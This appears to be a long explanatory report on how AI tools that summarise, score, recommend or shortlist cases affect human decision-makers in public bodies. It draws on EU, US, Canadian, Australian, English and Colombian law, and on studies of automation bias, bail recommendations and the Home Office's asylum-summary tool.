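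Offices have time to prepare, because Regulation 2026/1744, available on EUR-Lex, moved the start of the high-risk requirements for Annex III uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The requirements start on 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices and lifts. A tool already in use before its start date comes under the act only if its design changes significantly afterwards, but tools intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

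### What Article 14 requires of a high-risk tool

Article 14 requires the maker of a high-risk tool to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people assigned to oversee it must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, notice when it malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output, decide not to use the tool in a particular case, and stop it. The article names automation bias and requires that overseers be able to stay aware of it.

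The maker can build some of these measures into the product and leave others to the office using it. Under Article 26, that office must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them.

For the recommending version of the benefits tool, this means caseworkers need at least a way to depart from the recommendation and enough information to know when to do so. But Article 14 requires only that oversight be possible. An office could satisfy much of it on paper while its caseworkers followed every recommendation, so Green's objection to oversight rules applies here too. To find out whether caseworkers are actually making the decisions, an office will need evidence that the AI Act does not clearly require it to collect.

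### How much the output has to matter in North America

US federal agencies follow a 2025 memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget, M-25-21. It treats AI as high-impact when its output serves as "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights, safety or access to important services. AI can qualify whether or not a person oversees the decision. Agencies must test high-impact AI before launch, complete an impact assessment, keep monitoring the AI and give people a way to appeal.

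The phrase "a principal basis" allows a decision to have more than one. If a caseworker relies equally on a medical report and a score, the score could still qualify. A score she consults occasionally to break a tie probably would not. In cases between these, the agency has to judge how much weight the score carries, which is difficult if it has never compared decisions made with and without the tool.

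Colorado also regulates AI by its influence on a decision. Its 2024 AI act covered systems that make a consequential decision or are a "substantial factor" in making one. A factor could be substantial if it assisted the decision and was able to alter the outcome. The legislature postponed that act, then replaced it in May 2026 with Senate Bill 26-189, which is due to apply from January 2027. The new law covers technology used to "materially influence" a consequential decision, such as one about a job, a home or a loan. The phrase resembles the EU's, but a Colorado court need not interpret it the same way.

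Canada's Treasury Board *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* defines an automated decision system as technology that "assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers", so a federal department must follow the directive even if a person makes the final decision. The department completes an algorithmic impact assessment, which assigns the system one of four levels, and the department's duties increase with the level. The system may decide without direct human involvement at the two lower levels, but a person has to make the final decision at the two higher levels.

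This helps designers because the department doesn't have to prove that its caseworkers are independent before it knows whether the directive applies, and it can put its effort into safeguards that suit the stakes. But modest tools may need paperwork too. At the upper levels, it is also still unclear whether a person really decides, because the person who makes the final decision may only be signing it.

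### Duties that bind the decision-maker

In England and the many countries whose law derives from English law, two rules of administrative law apply to public bodies whatever tool they use. A body with discretion must not fetter it by applying a policy so rigidly that it never considers an exception. It also must not hand the decision to anyone the law has not authorised to make it.

In the leading English case on fettering, British Oxygen applied for investment grants towards a great many gas cylinders that had cost it about £20 each. The Board of Trade had a policy of refusing grants for items that cost less than £25. In 1970 the House of Lords found the policy lawful. Lord Reid said that a large authority may follow a policy so precise that it amounts to a rule, provided it is "always willing to listen to anyone with something new to say".

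The neighbourhood grants council would have to meet that standard. It may decide that it will usually refuse projects with a low chance of finishing on time. But a cut-off that sets applications aside unread would stop it from hearing about the flood at the lunch club's hall.

The closest parallel on delegation is the 1970 case of H Lavender and Son, a company that wanted to dig gravel from farmland. The housing minister refused permission because his policy was to refuse whenever the agriculture minister objected. The High Court quashed the refusal because the agriculture minister had in effect made the decision, even though the housing minister had signed it. A claimant could make the same argument about a caseworker who refuses whenever the tool recommends refusal.

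These rules protect discretion only where officials have it, and they have none where legislation fixes the result, as Australia's rules do for home-care funding levels. Officials may ordinarily decide in a minister's name, so delegation rules are also less strict than they may seem. Using a tool for advice is not delegation, so a claimant alleging delegation would need evidence that caseworkers had stopped considering the claims themselves.

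A computer's output may not count as a decision under Australian law. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the tax office had told a taxpayer in a computer-generated letter that a lump sum would settle his debt, including the interest. He paid, but the office later demanded more interest and said that nobody had decided to waive it. The Full Federal Court agreed with the office by two judges to one. The majority held that a decision ordinarily requires a person to reach a conclusion through a mental process and then express it outwardly, and that the letter had only the outward expression.

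Justice Kerr dissented, arguing that the legal idea of a decision has to keep up with how public bodies make decisions. His concern is reasonable because, on the majority's view, an office can disown a letter that a citizen has relied on, and someone harmed by an automated refusal might have no decision to challenge. Some Australian statutes avoid the problem by treating a computer's decision as the official's own. For tools not covered by such a statute, the designer should make sure a named person reaches a conclusion before any letter goes out.

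Colombia's Constitutional Court reviewed a judge's use of ChatGPT in ruling T-323 of 2024. The judge, in Cartagena, had ruled that a health insurer should waive charges for an autistic child's treatment, and had included answers from ChatGPT in the judgment. The court upheld the outcome and found no breach of due process, because the judge had reached his decision before he consulted the chatbot. It held that AI may not replace a judge's own reasoning, and that judges who use it must disclose its use and verify its output. It also ordered the judiciary's governing council to issue guidelines.

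The order of events mattered in that case, and a designer can control it. If the tool withholds its answer until the judge has recorded a provisional view, there is evidence that she formed one before seeing the answer. The evidence is limited because she may still change her mind to match the chatbot, but the change would be visible in the record.

### Three versions of one benefits tool

The table applies each test to the three versions of the sickness benefit tool, as if every law covered the office. "Inside" means that the law's duties or limits apply, not that the tool is illegal.

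| Law and its test | Whom it binds | Cites rules | Scores | Recommends |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GDPR, Article 22: "based solely on automated processing" | Public bodies and companies | Outside | Inside if caseworkers draw strongly on the score | Inside if caseworkers only confirm |
| UK act of 2025: "no meaningful human involvement" | Public bodies and companies | Outside | Inside if review is a formality | Inside if review is a formality |
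| EU AI Act, Article 6(3): "materially influence" | Makers and users of AI | Exempt if the references are general | Inside | Inside |
| California privacy regulations: "replace" or "substantially replace" | Businesses | Outside | Inside if the caseworker lacks skill, information or authority | Same as for scores |
| US memorandum M-25-21: "a principal basis" | Federal agencies | Probably outside | Inside if the score carries enough weight | Probably inside |
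| Colorado's 2026 law: "materially influence" | Mainly businesses | Probably outside | Inside if the score affects outcomes | Probably inside |
| Canada's directive: "assists or replaces" | Federal departments | Arguable | Inside | Inside |
| Fettering and delegation | Public bodies with discretion | Breach if staff treat guidelines as binding | Breach if a cut-off allows no exceptions | Breach if staff always follow the tool |
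| *Pintarich*: a mental process, outwardly expressed | Australian officials | Met | Met if a caseworker reaches a conclusion | Doubtful if nobody considers the claim |
| Colombia's T-323: no replacing the judge's reasoning | Judges | Allowed with checking | Doubtful if it stands in for weighing the evidence | Barred if it replaces the judge's reasoning |

The version that cites rules does best, but it could still lead caseworkers to refuse claims that they had discretion to grant. This could happen if it lists the guideline under which back pain rarely qualifies but omits the exception for people awaiting surgery. The AI Act exemption would not protect the office from a legal challenge alleging that it had fettered its discretion.

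The AI Act classes the scoring version as high-risk before anyone has used it, but whether Article 22 applies depends on what happens to low-scoring claimants. The article could therefore cover the software in an office that follows the scores but not in one that does not. A hidden cut-off makes the office's position worse. If the software automatically refuses claims that score below 40, no caseworker takes part in those decisions, however carefully caseworkers review the rest.

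The recommending version is also high-risk under the AI Act, but Article 22 may not apply if caseworkers examine the evidence, have time to disagree and sometimes do. The AI Act and Canada's directive classify a tool mainly by its documented purpose, so the office can apply them before buying it. The answers under the GDPR, the UK act and the rules on fettering and delegation depend on how caseworkers behave, so they can change even if the software doesn't. If the office doubles each caseworker's daily claims, for example, Article 22 may start to apply to a tool it didn't cover before.

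## Choosing what the tool shows: a report, a score or a recommendation

Suppose the grants tool estimates that the lunch club has a 60% chance of installing its cooker on time. The council could show the panel the facts behind that estimate, such as the club's reliance on volunteers and the flood that delayed its last project. It could instead show the number 60, or set a cut-off at 70% and show the word "decline".

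A panellist who already knows the score and the cut-off could work out that word herself, so it gives her no new information. Evidence from cockpits and courts suggests that adding it would still change some of her decisions, which would mean that people don't treat a tool's output only as information.

### Descriptions and commands when the tool is wrong

Aviation researchers distinguish status displays, which show the pilot what is happening, from command displays, which show the pilot what to do. Icing is a good case for comparing them, because ice on the wing and ice on the tail can both cause a stall but need different responses.

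Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, tested 27 pilots in a flight simulator. Nine had no aid, nine had a status display that showed where ice had formed, and nine had a command display that showed how to respond to it. Each pilot flew 20 approaches, 16 of them with ice. The aids were right 70% of the time.

In icing conditions, pilots without an aid stalled in 30% of cases. Pilots with an aid stalled in 18% of cases when its information was accurate and 89% when it was wrong. At those rates, an aid that is right 70% of the time would lead to stalls in about 39% of cases, so pilots would do better without it. It would have to be right about 83% of the time to match the stall rate of pilots without an aid. Wrong information was especially harmful when the aid gave it as a command or when the icing conditions were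 unfamiliar.

A pilot who reads "ice on the tail" still has to choose a response, and while choosing she may notice that the controls don't feel as they would with tail ice. A command lets her skip that step, which saves time if the command is right but also removes a chance to notice that it is wrong.

Crocoll and Coury had reported a similar result in *Status or recommendation* (1990), using a simulated air-defence task. A decision aid's errors did more damage when it recommended an answer than when it only described the target.

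Eighteen experiments on degrees of automation, including these two, broadly fit the same pattern. Few reported effect sizes, so the best available comparison ranks the conditions within each experiment and correlates the ranks, on a scale from −1 to 1. More automation was associated with better routine performance (0.51) but worse performance when the automation broke down and people had to take over (−0.34). Both correlations were stronger in the six experiments where the automation went from analysing information to selecting an action (0.68 and −0.90).

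The −0.90 is weaker evidence than it looks, because only two of those six experiments tested a breakdown. A breakdown is also different from wrong advice. The grants panel, for example, would lose the tool halfway through the round and have to compare the remaining applications without it.

Barot describes an experiment closer to office work, in which clinicians chose treatments for fictitious psychiatric patients, some with a recommendation from a machine-learning system and some without. Overall, the recommendations made almost no difference to the quality of their choices. But when a recommendation was wrong, clinicians who saw it did worse than those who did not, so the good recommendations presumably helped about as much as the bad ones hurt. An office that measured only average accuracy would miss the harm done by the wrong recommendations.

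### What a recommendation added to a score in Kentucky

A recommendation can also change decisions even when the prediction behind it stays the same. To measure that effect, researchers need a place that used scores first and added recommendations later, as Kentucky did in 2011.

Judges there decide soon after an arrest whether a defendant must post money to leave jail. At the time, a court officer described the case by phone and the judge decided within a few minutes. The officer also filled in a checklist, mostly about criminal history, that gave each defendant up to 24 points. According to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides?*, 0 to 5 points meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 or more high. Judges heard the risk level but not the points.

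In June 2011 a new law began recommending lenient bail, meaning release without payment, for all defendants at low or moderate risk. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. A judge could override the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (2025) analysed about 131,000 first bail decisions from before and after the recommendation was introduced. The checklist stayed the same, so the recommendation gave no new information to a judge who already used the risk levels. Yet the share of lenient decisions for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose by 15 percentage points, from 31%, relative to the trend for high-risk defendants.

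That figure may overstate the effect, because the law also made judges consider the risk levels, which some had previously ignored. To isolate the recommendation, Albright compared defendants just below and just above the high-risk line, in four steps:

1. After the law, judges were 12.7 points more likely to be lenient just below the line, where the recommendation applied, than just above it.
2. A gap of 6.5 points had existed before the law. Defendants just below the line had a milder risk label and fewer felony convictions. Subtracting the old gap from the new one leaves 6.2 points.
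3. At the line between low and moderate risk, the label changes but the recommendation does not. The gap there was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after it, which suggests that judges had already used the labels in about 80% of cases.
4. Allowing for the other 20% puts the effect of the recommendation itself between 4.6 and 6.2 points. Judges were lenient with only 16% of defendants who scored 14, so this is an increase of 30–40%.

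As a further check, Albright looked at people arrested for minor offences who scored no points. A judge hardly needs a tool to see that these defendants are low risk, but the share of lenient decisions for this group still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

Albright's explanation is that the recommendation made mistakes less damaging for the judge. If a released defendant commits a crime, a judge who followed the recommendation can point to the legislature that wrote it. The court data don't show judges' motives, but their behavior around elections offers some indirect support. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* reports that judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then returned to normal soon afterwards. Judges who wanted protection from blame would be expected to act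 this way, although an election might make them harsher even without a tool.

After the law took effect, Kentucky's judges still required money bail or detained the defendant outright in more than half of the cases where the law recommended leniency. The American Constitution Society (2018) found that such reforms in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on incarceration rates, and that judges varied greatly in how closely they followed the tools. The finding on incarceration rates is compatible with Albright's result, because the first bail decision is only one of the things that determine how many people are in jail.

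Unlike the points, the recommendation also depended on a value judgement about how much risk to accept. The legislature set the cut-off at 14 points, which made about 90% of cases eligible for leniency, when judges had been lenient in only 32%. A cut-off of 4 points would have matched what judges were already doing, and the same checklist would then have recommended leniency far less often.

The missing "release" recommendation may not fully explain the halving of releases at US Immigration and Customs Enforcement, because the agency changed its risk predictions at the same time. Albright also cites Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012), who used mistakes people made in calculating the sentences recommended by guidelines to study how recommendations affect judges. When a mistake made the recommendation too high or too low, it changed the sentences that judges imposed.

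### How a recommendation can settle doubtful cases

McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model decision-makers who dislike an error more if they made it by going against a recommendation. These decision-makers might fear an audit or a lawsuit. They might also treat the recommendation as a reference point and feel losses from that point more strongly than gains, as psychologists often find people do.

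Suppose the panel has to decide, for each project it funds, whether to hold back half the money until the work is finished. Let *p* be a panellist's estimate of the probability that the project finishes late. Holding money back from a punctual project has a cost *a*, because the club may have to borrow. Paying a late project in full has a cost *b*. The expected cost of holding back is (1 − *p*)*a* and the expected cost of paying is *pb*, so she should hold back when

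$$p > \frac{a}{a+b}$$

If both errors are equally bad, she holds back money when *p*, the chance that a project finishes late, exceeds 1/2. The lunch club has a 40% chance of finishing late, so it gets all its money at the start.

Suppose that an error made against the tool's recommendation adds 1 to her loss. If the tool recommends paying in full, the loss from holding back needlessly is 2 and the loss from paying a late project is still 1, so her threshold rises to 2/(2 + 1), or 2/3. If the tool recommends holding back, the two losses swap and her threshold falls to 1/(1 + 2), or 1/3.

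| Project | Chance of finishing late | No recommendation | Tool recommends "pay in full" | Tool recommends "hold back" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Street festival | 5% | Pay | Pay | Pay |
| Lunch club's cooker | 40% | Pay | Pay | Hold back |
| Bicycle workshop | 60% | Hold back | Pay | Hold back |
| Community play | 80% | Hold back | Hold back | Hold back |

The recommendation determines the decision when a project's chance of finishing late is between 1/3 and 2/3, and the panellist's own judgement determines the rest. If the projects' chances are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, the recommendation determines a third of the decisions. With the same even spread, the share is *k*/(2 + *k*) if each error carries a penalty of 1, plus an extra *k* when the panellist went against the tool. An extra penalty of 3 would make the share 60%.

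In this model, *p* already includes whatever the panellist has learned from the recommendation. She may reasonably raise her estimate because the tool has data she lacks. The recommendation also shifts her threshold, which makes her ignore some of what she knows about the project. McLaughlin and Spiess show that the loss can be large enough to make any recommendation worse than none.

They also show that the best recommendation may differ from the action the tool would take if it were deciding alone. When people are too reluctant to depart from a particular recommendation, the tool should generally give it less often.

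This matters for grants because a panel's mistake is easier to see when it funds a project that fails than when it rejects one that would have succeeded. A panellist therefore risks more by ignoring a recommendation to decline than by ignoring one to fund, so a tool that issues both equally readily will push the panel towards refusal.

The effect the model predicts is in the same direction as the Kentucky result, but nobody has measured the extra penalty that a real judge or panellist attaches to going against a tool. The thresholds of 1/3 and 2/3 illustrate the mechanism and do not estimate its size.

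### Why a score is not neutral either

One remedy is to show the score without a recommendation. In the model, someone who already has the score gains nothing from also seeing a recommendation. But people may read a recommendation into the score. For example, a doctor who sees a high risk of disease may feel expected to order a test. McLaughlin and Spiess find that the same distortion can return when people read scores this way.

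A score can also make people care more about whatever it measures. Green and Chen tested this in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (2021) by asking 2,140 members of the public to make simulated decisions about releasing defendants before trial or approving government loans for home improvements. Both decisions require people to weigh risk against other goals, such as a defendant's liberty or a family's need for repairs.

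Seeing an algorithm's risk assessment changed how participants weighed risk. In the bail task they reacted more strongly to increases in perceived risk, which widened the racial disparity in detention by 1.9%. In the loan task they became more cautious overall, which reduced lending by 8.3%. These shifts counteracted the potential benefit of more accurate predictions. The participants were not officials, and an experienced loan officer might react less. But the loan task resembles a grants panel's work.

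In an earlier experiment by Green and Chen, which Barot summarises, participants saw a description of a defendant and a risk score, then estimated the defendant's chance of reoffending. They did worse than the algorithm alone and could not tell how well they or the algorithm had performed. They were also biased against certain kinds of defendant, which amplified the algorithm's bias.

If the council puts a punctuality score beside each project, the panel may give punctuality more weight than the council intended. The council could add a score for need to offset this, but it would then have to reduce another disputed question to a number.

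A score also hides differences between cases that get the same number. Sokol, Fackler and Vogt (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making*, imagine two hospital patients, one getting better and one getting worse. When their readings are the same, a model that uses only current readings gives both the same prediction, although one is nearly ready to go home and the other will soon need critical care. A doctor could tell them apart from a report of how their readings had changed.

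Sokol and colleagues argue that "decision support" is often a misnomer, because most such tools present a ready-made conclusion that competes with the doctor's own. Their article does not test an alternative design.

### Alternatives to a single answer

In 2023, the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed one alternative, called evaluative AI. The person names the options she is considering, and the tool gives evidence for and against each without having to recommend one. For the lunch club, evidence for paying in full might be two written quotes and a fitter who is ready to start. Evidence against might be the late finish last time and a budget with nothing set aside for surprises.

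In *Towards the New XAI* (2024), Miller and colleagues later tested a version of this idea against a recommendation and an explanation without a recommendation. In their study, people who received evidence on both sides decided more accurately and relied less on the tool, but they were slightly more likely to reject good advice than people who received a recommendation. The tool still chooses which evidence to show, so it can influence the panel through what it omits, as a summary can.

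Giving a range is simpler. If the tool shows that the lunch club's chance of finishing on time is between 45% and 75%, a panellist can see that a 70% cut-off falls inside the range, so the tool cannot determine whether the club is above or below it. A panellist shown only the number 60 could assume that it can. The range is useful only if the council has checked it against past projects, and a panellist in a hurry may just take the midpoint.

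A tool can also list several options without marking any as the default. Cresswell and colleagues tested this on classification tasks in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024). Their tool gave a short list of possible answers when its uncertainty was low and a longer one when it was high. People did better with these lists than with fixed-length lists that were equally likely to contain the right answer. For the grants panel, the list might be "pay in full", "pay in two instalments" and "pay after an inspection". The order should vary between cases, or the first option may become a default. The form also needs a space for an answer that is not on the list.

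Finally, the tool can withhold a recommendation when its prediction is uncertain. McLaughlin and Spiess add a neutral output to their model. In their example, the person and the tool each have half of the relevant information. If going against the tool carries no extra penalty, the tool should recommend one action in a third of cases, the other action in another third, and neither in the middle third. If departing from the cautious recommendation carries a penalty, the tool should give that recommendation less often.

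They also consider a tool that normally shows a score but withholds it when the score is close to the point where the decision would change. If people used scores perfectly, this would only do harm, because it discards information. But when people defer too much to scores, withholding a few of the least informative ones can improve decisions, because people then make better use of what they themselves know.

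In the model, a suitable neutral zone guarantees that the person and the tool together do at least as well as the better of the two alone. Most of the combinations that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed did not meet that standard. The guarantee depends on people interpreting the neutral output correctly and feeling no pressure from it. If the grants tool gives the neutral output mainly for weak applications, the panel will soon read it as "decline".

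In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2022), Bondi and colleagues used conservation data to test a system that passed a case to a person when its own prediction seemed unreliable. People were more accurate when they were told that the system had passed the case on but were not shown its prediction. This result is a reason not to show a weak prediction just in case it helps.

### Explanations from language models

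A language model can easily produce a report, a score or a recommendation and add a fluent justification to each. Kim and colleagues tested how such justifications affect reliance in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), where 308 people answered factual questions with a model's help. Explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, whether the answers were right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the model cited sources or when its explanation was inconsistent.

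In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Steyvers and colleagues found that people who read a model's standard explanations overestimated how often its answers were right. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers, even when the extra length did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Rewording the explanations to reflect the model's own confidence reduced the problem.

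Both experiments used questions with known answers. A panel would find it harder to notice that a persuasive paragraph had misled it on a question of value. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but that does not make their explanations more useful for identifying wrong answers. The grants tool should keep its comments short and link each piece of evidence to the passage in the application that supports it.

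### When a recommendation is worth the cost

Recommendations save time, which is sometimes what matters most. A pilot whose aircraft is about to stall may not have time to interpret a description, so a command can be the better choice even if it is sometimes wrong. Few public decisions are that urgent. If a grants panel has only three hours, for example, the council can give it more time.

Accuracy can also justify a recommendation. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2022) found that 90% of the bail judges it studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most judges' overrides were no better than random. If an office has similar evidence about its own staff and agrees with the goal the algorithm was designed for, a recommendation may prevent more errors than it causes. But if the office wants staff to follow the tool almost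 every time, it would be more honest to automate the decision openly and give people a right of appeal.

A recommendation can also carry out a policy that an elected body has chosen. Kentucky's legislature wanted fewer defendants to pay for their release, and its recommendation moved judges in that direction. Using a recommendation this way is legitimate if the legislature publishes the cut-off and answers for it. A vendor who picks the same cut-off while configuring the software doesn't have the authority to set that policy.

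The table compares the options for one panellist with 400 applications. The times are rough assumptions: ten seconds to look at a score or a recommendation, two minutes to read evidence on both sides, and ten minutes to read a full application.

| Output | Time for 400 applications | Main danger | Where it fits best |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recommendation | About 1 hour | People follow wrong advice, especially in doubtful cases | Urgent decisions, published policies, or tasks where overrides make results worse |
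| Score | About 1 hour | People give too much weight to what it measures | A prediction that tests have shown to be accurate |
| Range | A little over 1 hour | People use the midpoint and ignore the rest | An accurate prediction with a lot of uncertainty |
| Several options, no default | 1 hour or more | People overlook options that are not listed | Choosing conditions or a form of payment |
| Evidence for and against | About 13 hours | The tool leaves out something important | Judging the merits of a case |
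| Recommendation only when confident | About 23 hours, if the tool is unsure about a third and the panellist reads those in full | Silence becomes a signal | Tasks where the tool knows when it is likely to be wrong |

The council can choose a different output for each question. The tool can recommend returning a budget that does not add up, subject to a clerk's check. It can give a range for the chance that a project will finish on time, if its predictions for past projects were accurate. It should give the panel evidence on both sides, with no overall score, when the question is whether the cooker deserves the money more than the festival.

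## Checking how summaries, shortlists and drafts shape the outcome

Suppose the council gives up scores and recommendations, and its tool now summarises the applications, passes a shortlist to the panel and drafts the letters after the vote. The lunch club could still lose its cooker, even though the council can say that the tool only reports and the nine residents make every choice. The summary might omit the flood, the shortlist might exclude the application, or the letter might refuse a project that the panel meant to fund.

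### Omission and framing in summaries

One summary of the lunch club's application might read "last project finished six months late" and another "completed its last project despite a flood". The first makes the club look unreliable and the second makes it look resilient, but both are true, so a clerk who checks them against the application will find no error.

The UK Home Office, the interior ministry, uses summaries for much weightier decisions. Transcripts of asylum interviews can run to 50 pages or more, and its Asylum Case Summarisation tool uses a language model to condense them for the official who decides the claim. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reports on a 2024 pilot in which officials logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without it. Those with the tool got through each transcript 23 minutes faster, a saving of 32%, which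 implies about 49 minutes instead of 72.

In the pilot, specialists read every summary before officials did and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete. Reviewers later sampled the decisions and found that a similar share were sound with and without the tool. This result is reassuring only about good summaries, because with the bad ones removed, the pilot could not show whether officials would have noticed them.

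The evaluators asked the officials they interviewed whether the summaries had influenced decisions, and none thought so. But interviews are a poor way to detect omissions, because people cannot report the effect of a fact they did not know was missing.

The pilot was also too small to test whether outcomes changed for each group of claimants, although it found no significant difference for the most common nationality. *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026), by Open Rights Group, a digital-rights organisation that campaigns against the tool, points out that nobody knows how the bad summaries are distributed by nationality, language or case complexity. If they are concentrated among speakers of one language, an average error rate would not show this.

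The tool went live in late April 2026. Norris (2026), the minister then responsible, told Parliament in a written answer, *Asylum*, that officials must still read all the evidence before they decide a claim. Specialists now check only a sample of the summaries. Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports that 22% of the 203 they checked between April and July failed, and 30 of the 56 that went to a second stage failed there. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* puts the sample at 0.3% of all summaries, but that share rests on an estimate of the total, which the Home Office has not disclosed.

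The marking standard seems to have changed since the pilot, so the 22% does not prove that the tool got worse. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, quotes a Home Office disclosure about the marking form, under which a summary fails if it does not help the reader get to know the case or scores badly for factual consistency. The specialists also score whether it leaves out the most important facts, but a low score for this cannot make it fail. An accurate, useful-looking summary could therefore pass without the one fact that decides the claim. The claimant is best placed to notice the missing fact, but the Home Office neither tells her about the summary nor shows it to her.

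Illingworth also objects to how ministers present the time saved. The 23 minutes would otherwise be spent reading the transcript, so in Illingworth's view officials save time only to the extent that the summary replaces the transcript. A milder possibility is that the summary helps officials read the full record faster because they already know the outline of the case, which would fit their description of it in the pilot as a refresher. The evaluation does not show which explanation is correct.

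Officials are more likely to skim when they are under pressure of work. *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026), the borders inspector's report, includes a July 2025 survey in which 84% of decision-makers said that senior managers prioritised the quantity of their output. The Home Office maintains that the tools only help trained caseworkers navigate records and policy, and that nobody can use them in isolation, according to *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). This describes the tools' purpose, but nobody has published findings from live use on how much of the transcript officials read once they have a summary.

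### Notes that become the record

Social workers use similar tools to turn recorded conversations into case notes. In 2025, the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the effects of AI on society, interviewed 39 social workers and managers in 17 councils in England and Scotland about these tools. CASCAIDr (2026), an organisation concerned with adult social care law, recounts that social workers have to sign off the notes, but that some skim them and paste them into the file. Parker (2026), a member of the institute, reports in the article *Scribe and prejudice* that checking took some people minutes and others hours.

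The interviews show that an instruction to check the output can lead to very different amounts of checking, but there were too few interviews to show how many errors reach the files.

A mistake in these notes can affect decisions that someone else makes much later. *Family justice "at risk from AI transcription tools"* (Hilborne, 2026) reports a warning that the tools are already affecting the integrity of written documents, with significant risks for family justice. A judge deciding where a child will live has not heard the original conversation, so if the notes leave out the mother's explanation for a missed appointment, nothing in the file will prompt the judge to ask for it.

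Meers, Leishman and Salter (2026), in *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools*, randomly assigned 1,127 carers to one of three scenarios, in which a social worker took notes by hand, used AI notes after checking them, or used AI notes without checking them. According to slides from CELCIS, carers were fairly happy with AI notes as long as a person checked them, but strongly disliked unchecked ones. Their acceptance therefore depends on checking, which the Ada Lovelace interviews showed to be very uneven.

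Human notes are incomplete too. In TechTarget's *AI scribes may miss critical SDOH data*, the nursing researcher Maxim Topaz describes a home-care study in which about half of the problems raised during visits never reached the patient's record. An AI tool could omit a lot and still do better than that. Somebody has to compare the notes with the conversation to check whether it does, but Topaz says most medical note-taking systems discard the audio and transcript soon after producing the note.

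How often readers catch a tool's errors matters as much as how often the tool makes them. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed 24 professionals fifteen AI-written analyses of reasoning problems and asked whether each was correct. The researchers had planted a wrong conclusion after sound reasoning in seven of the analyses. The estimated chance of catching the error was 25% for the shortest analyses, 54% for medium ones and 31% for the longest, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

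Those figures are only weak evidence in favour of medium-length text, because the seven errors were spread over three lengths, leaving two or three questions behind each figure, and the margins of error overlap. There is stronger evidence that people accepted most of the wrong conclusions, even with the correct reasoning directly above. The experiment varied length but not framing, and its participants judged arguments rather than applicants. Still, an omission should be harder to catch than a contradiction, because the reader has nothing on the page to compare it with.

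A council can make its summaries easier to check by linking each statement to the passage that supports it. The Home Office left such references out of its pilot to keep the software simple, and some users said this limited the time they saved. In an experiment by Kim and colleagues, participants relied less on a model's wrong answers when it cited sources.

Links help a reader find distorted statements but not omissions. To reveal omissions, the software can highlight every passage of the application that the summary doesn't link to, so a panellist can see that the summary leaves out the paragraph about the flood. The council can also send the summary to the club and allow a week for corrections. Both measures would also suit summaries of public consultations, where an omission can leave out a minority's view. The evidence for them is much weaker than for links. They are based on reasoning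 about how omissions happen, and the Home Office pilot tested neither.

### What a shortlist rules out

Summaries at least leave all 400 applications in front of the panel. Suppose the tool instead shortlists only 100, which cuts each panellist's reading from 67 hours to about 17. To see what the panel could miss, imagine that it had read all 400 without the tool and chosen its 60 projects, and that 15 of those were missing from the tool's shortlist.

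| | On the shortlist | Set aside | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Panel would have funded | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| Panel would have declined | 55 | 285 | 340 |
| Total | 100 | 300 | 400 |

Before the meeting, the tool has ruled out a quarter of the projects the panel would have chosen. The residents unknowingly fill those 15 places with projects they like less. They may argue over every application they see and vote freely, and no overrides will be recorded.

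A developer could present the same shortlist as a success. The tool's 100 applications included 45 of the panel's 60, while a random 100 would have included about 15. Of the 300 it set aside, the panel would have declined 285, so 95% of the exclusions were right. That is less impressive than it sounds, because the panel has to decline 340 of the 400, so even random exclusions would be right 85% of the time.

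The UK's Department for Work and Pensions reviews some claims for Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit, to look for fraud and mistaken payments. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reports that the department is testing a machine learning model that helps choose which claims to review. Staff still decide whether to change a payment or close a claim.

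The department argues that better selection will catch more incorrect payments, and says its reviews have already saved £1.7 billion. It keeps some criteria secret to protect the benefit system. It promises to apply its existing safeguards and equality standards, and to consider alternatives if the model performs badly.

The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, replies that the department's earlier tools disproportionately flagged older people, disabled people and claimants from outside the UK. A model that learns from past cases could repeat the pattern. The group is also concerned that claimants learn little about why they were selected, and that the review itself is stressful. It reports that only 21% of reviews find a payment error.

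The promise that staff will decide applies to the outcome of a review, but much of the critics' concern is about having to go through one. For people whose review finds nothing wrong with their payments, the decision that matters is their selection. At the 21% rate, they make up 790 of every 1,000 people put through this intrusive process.

But the 21% and the £1.7 billion both describe the review programme as a whole, so neither is evidence for or against the new model. If better selection doubled the rate to 42%, 500 reviews would find as many errors as 1,000 do now, and far fewer people would face a needless review.

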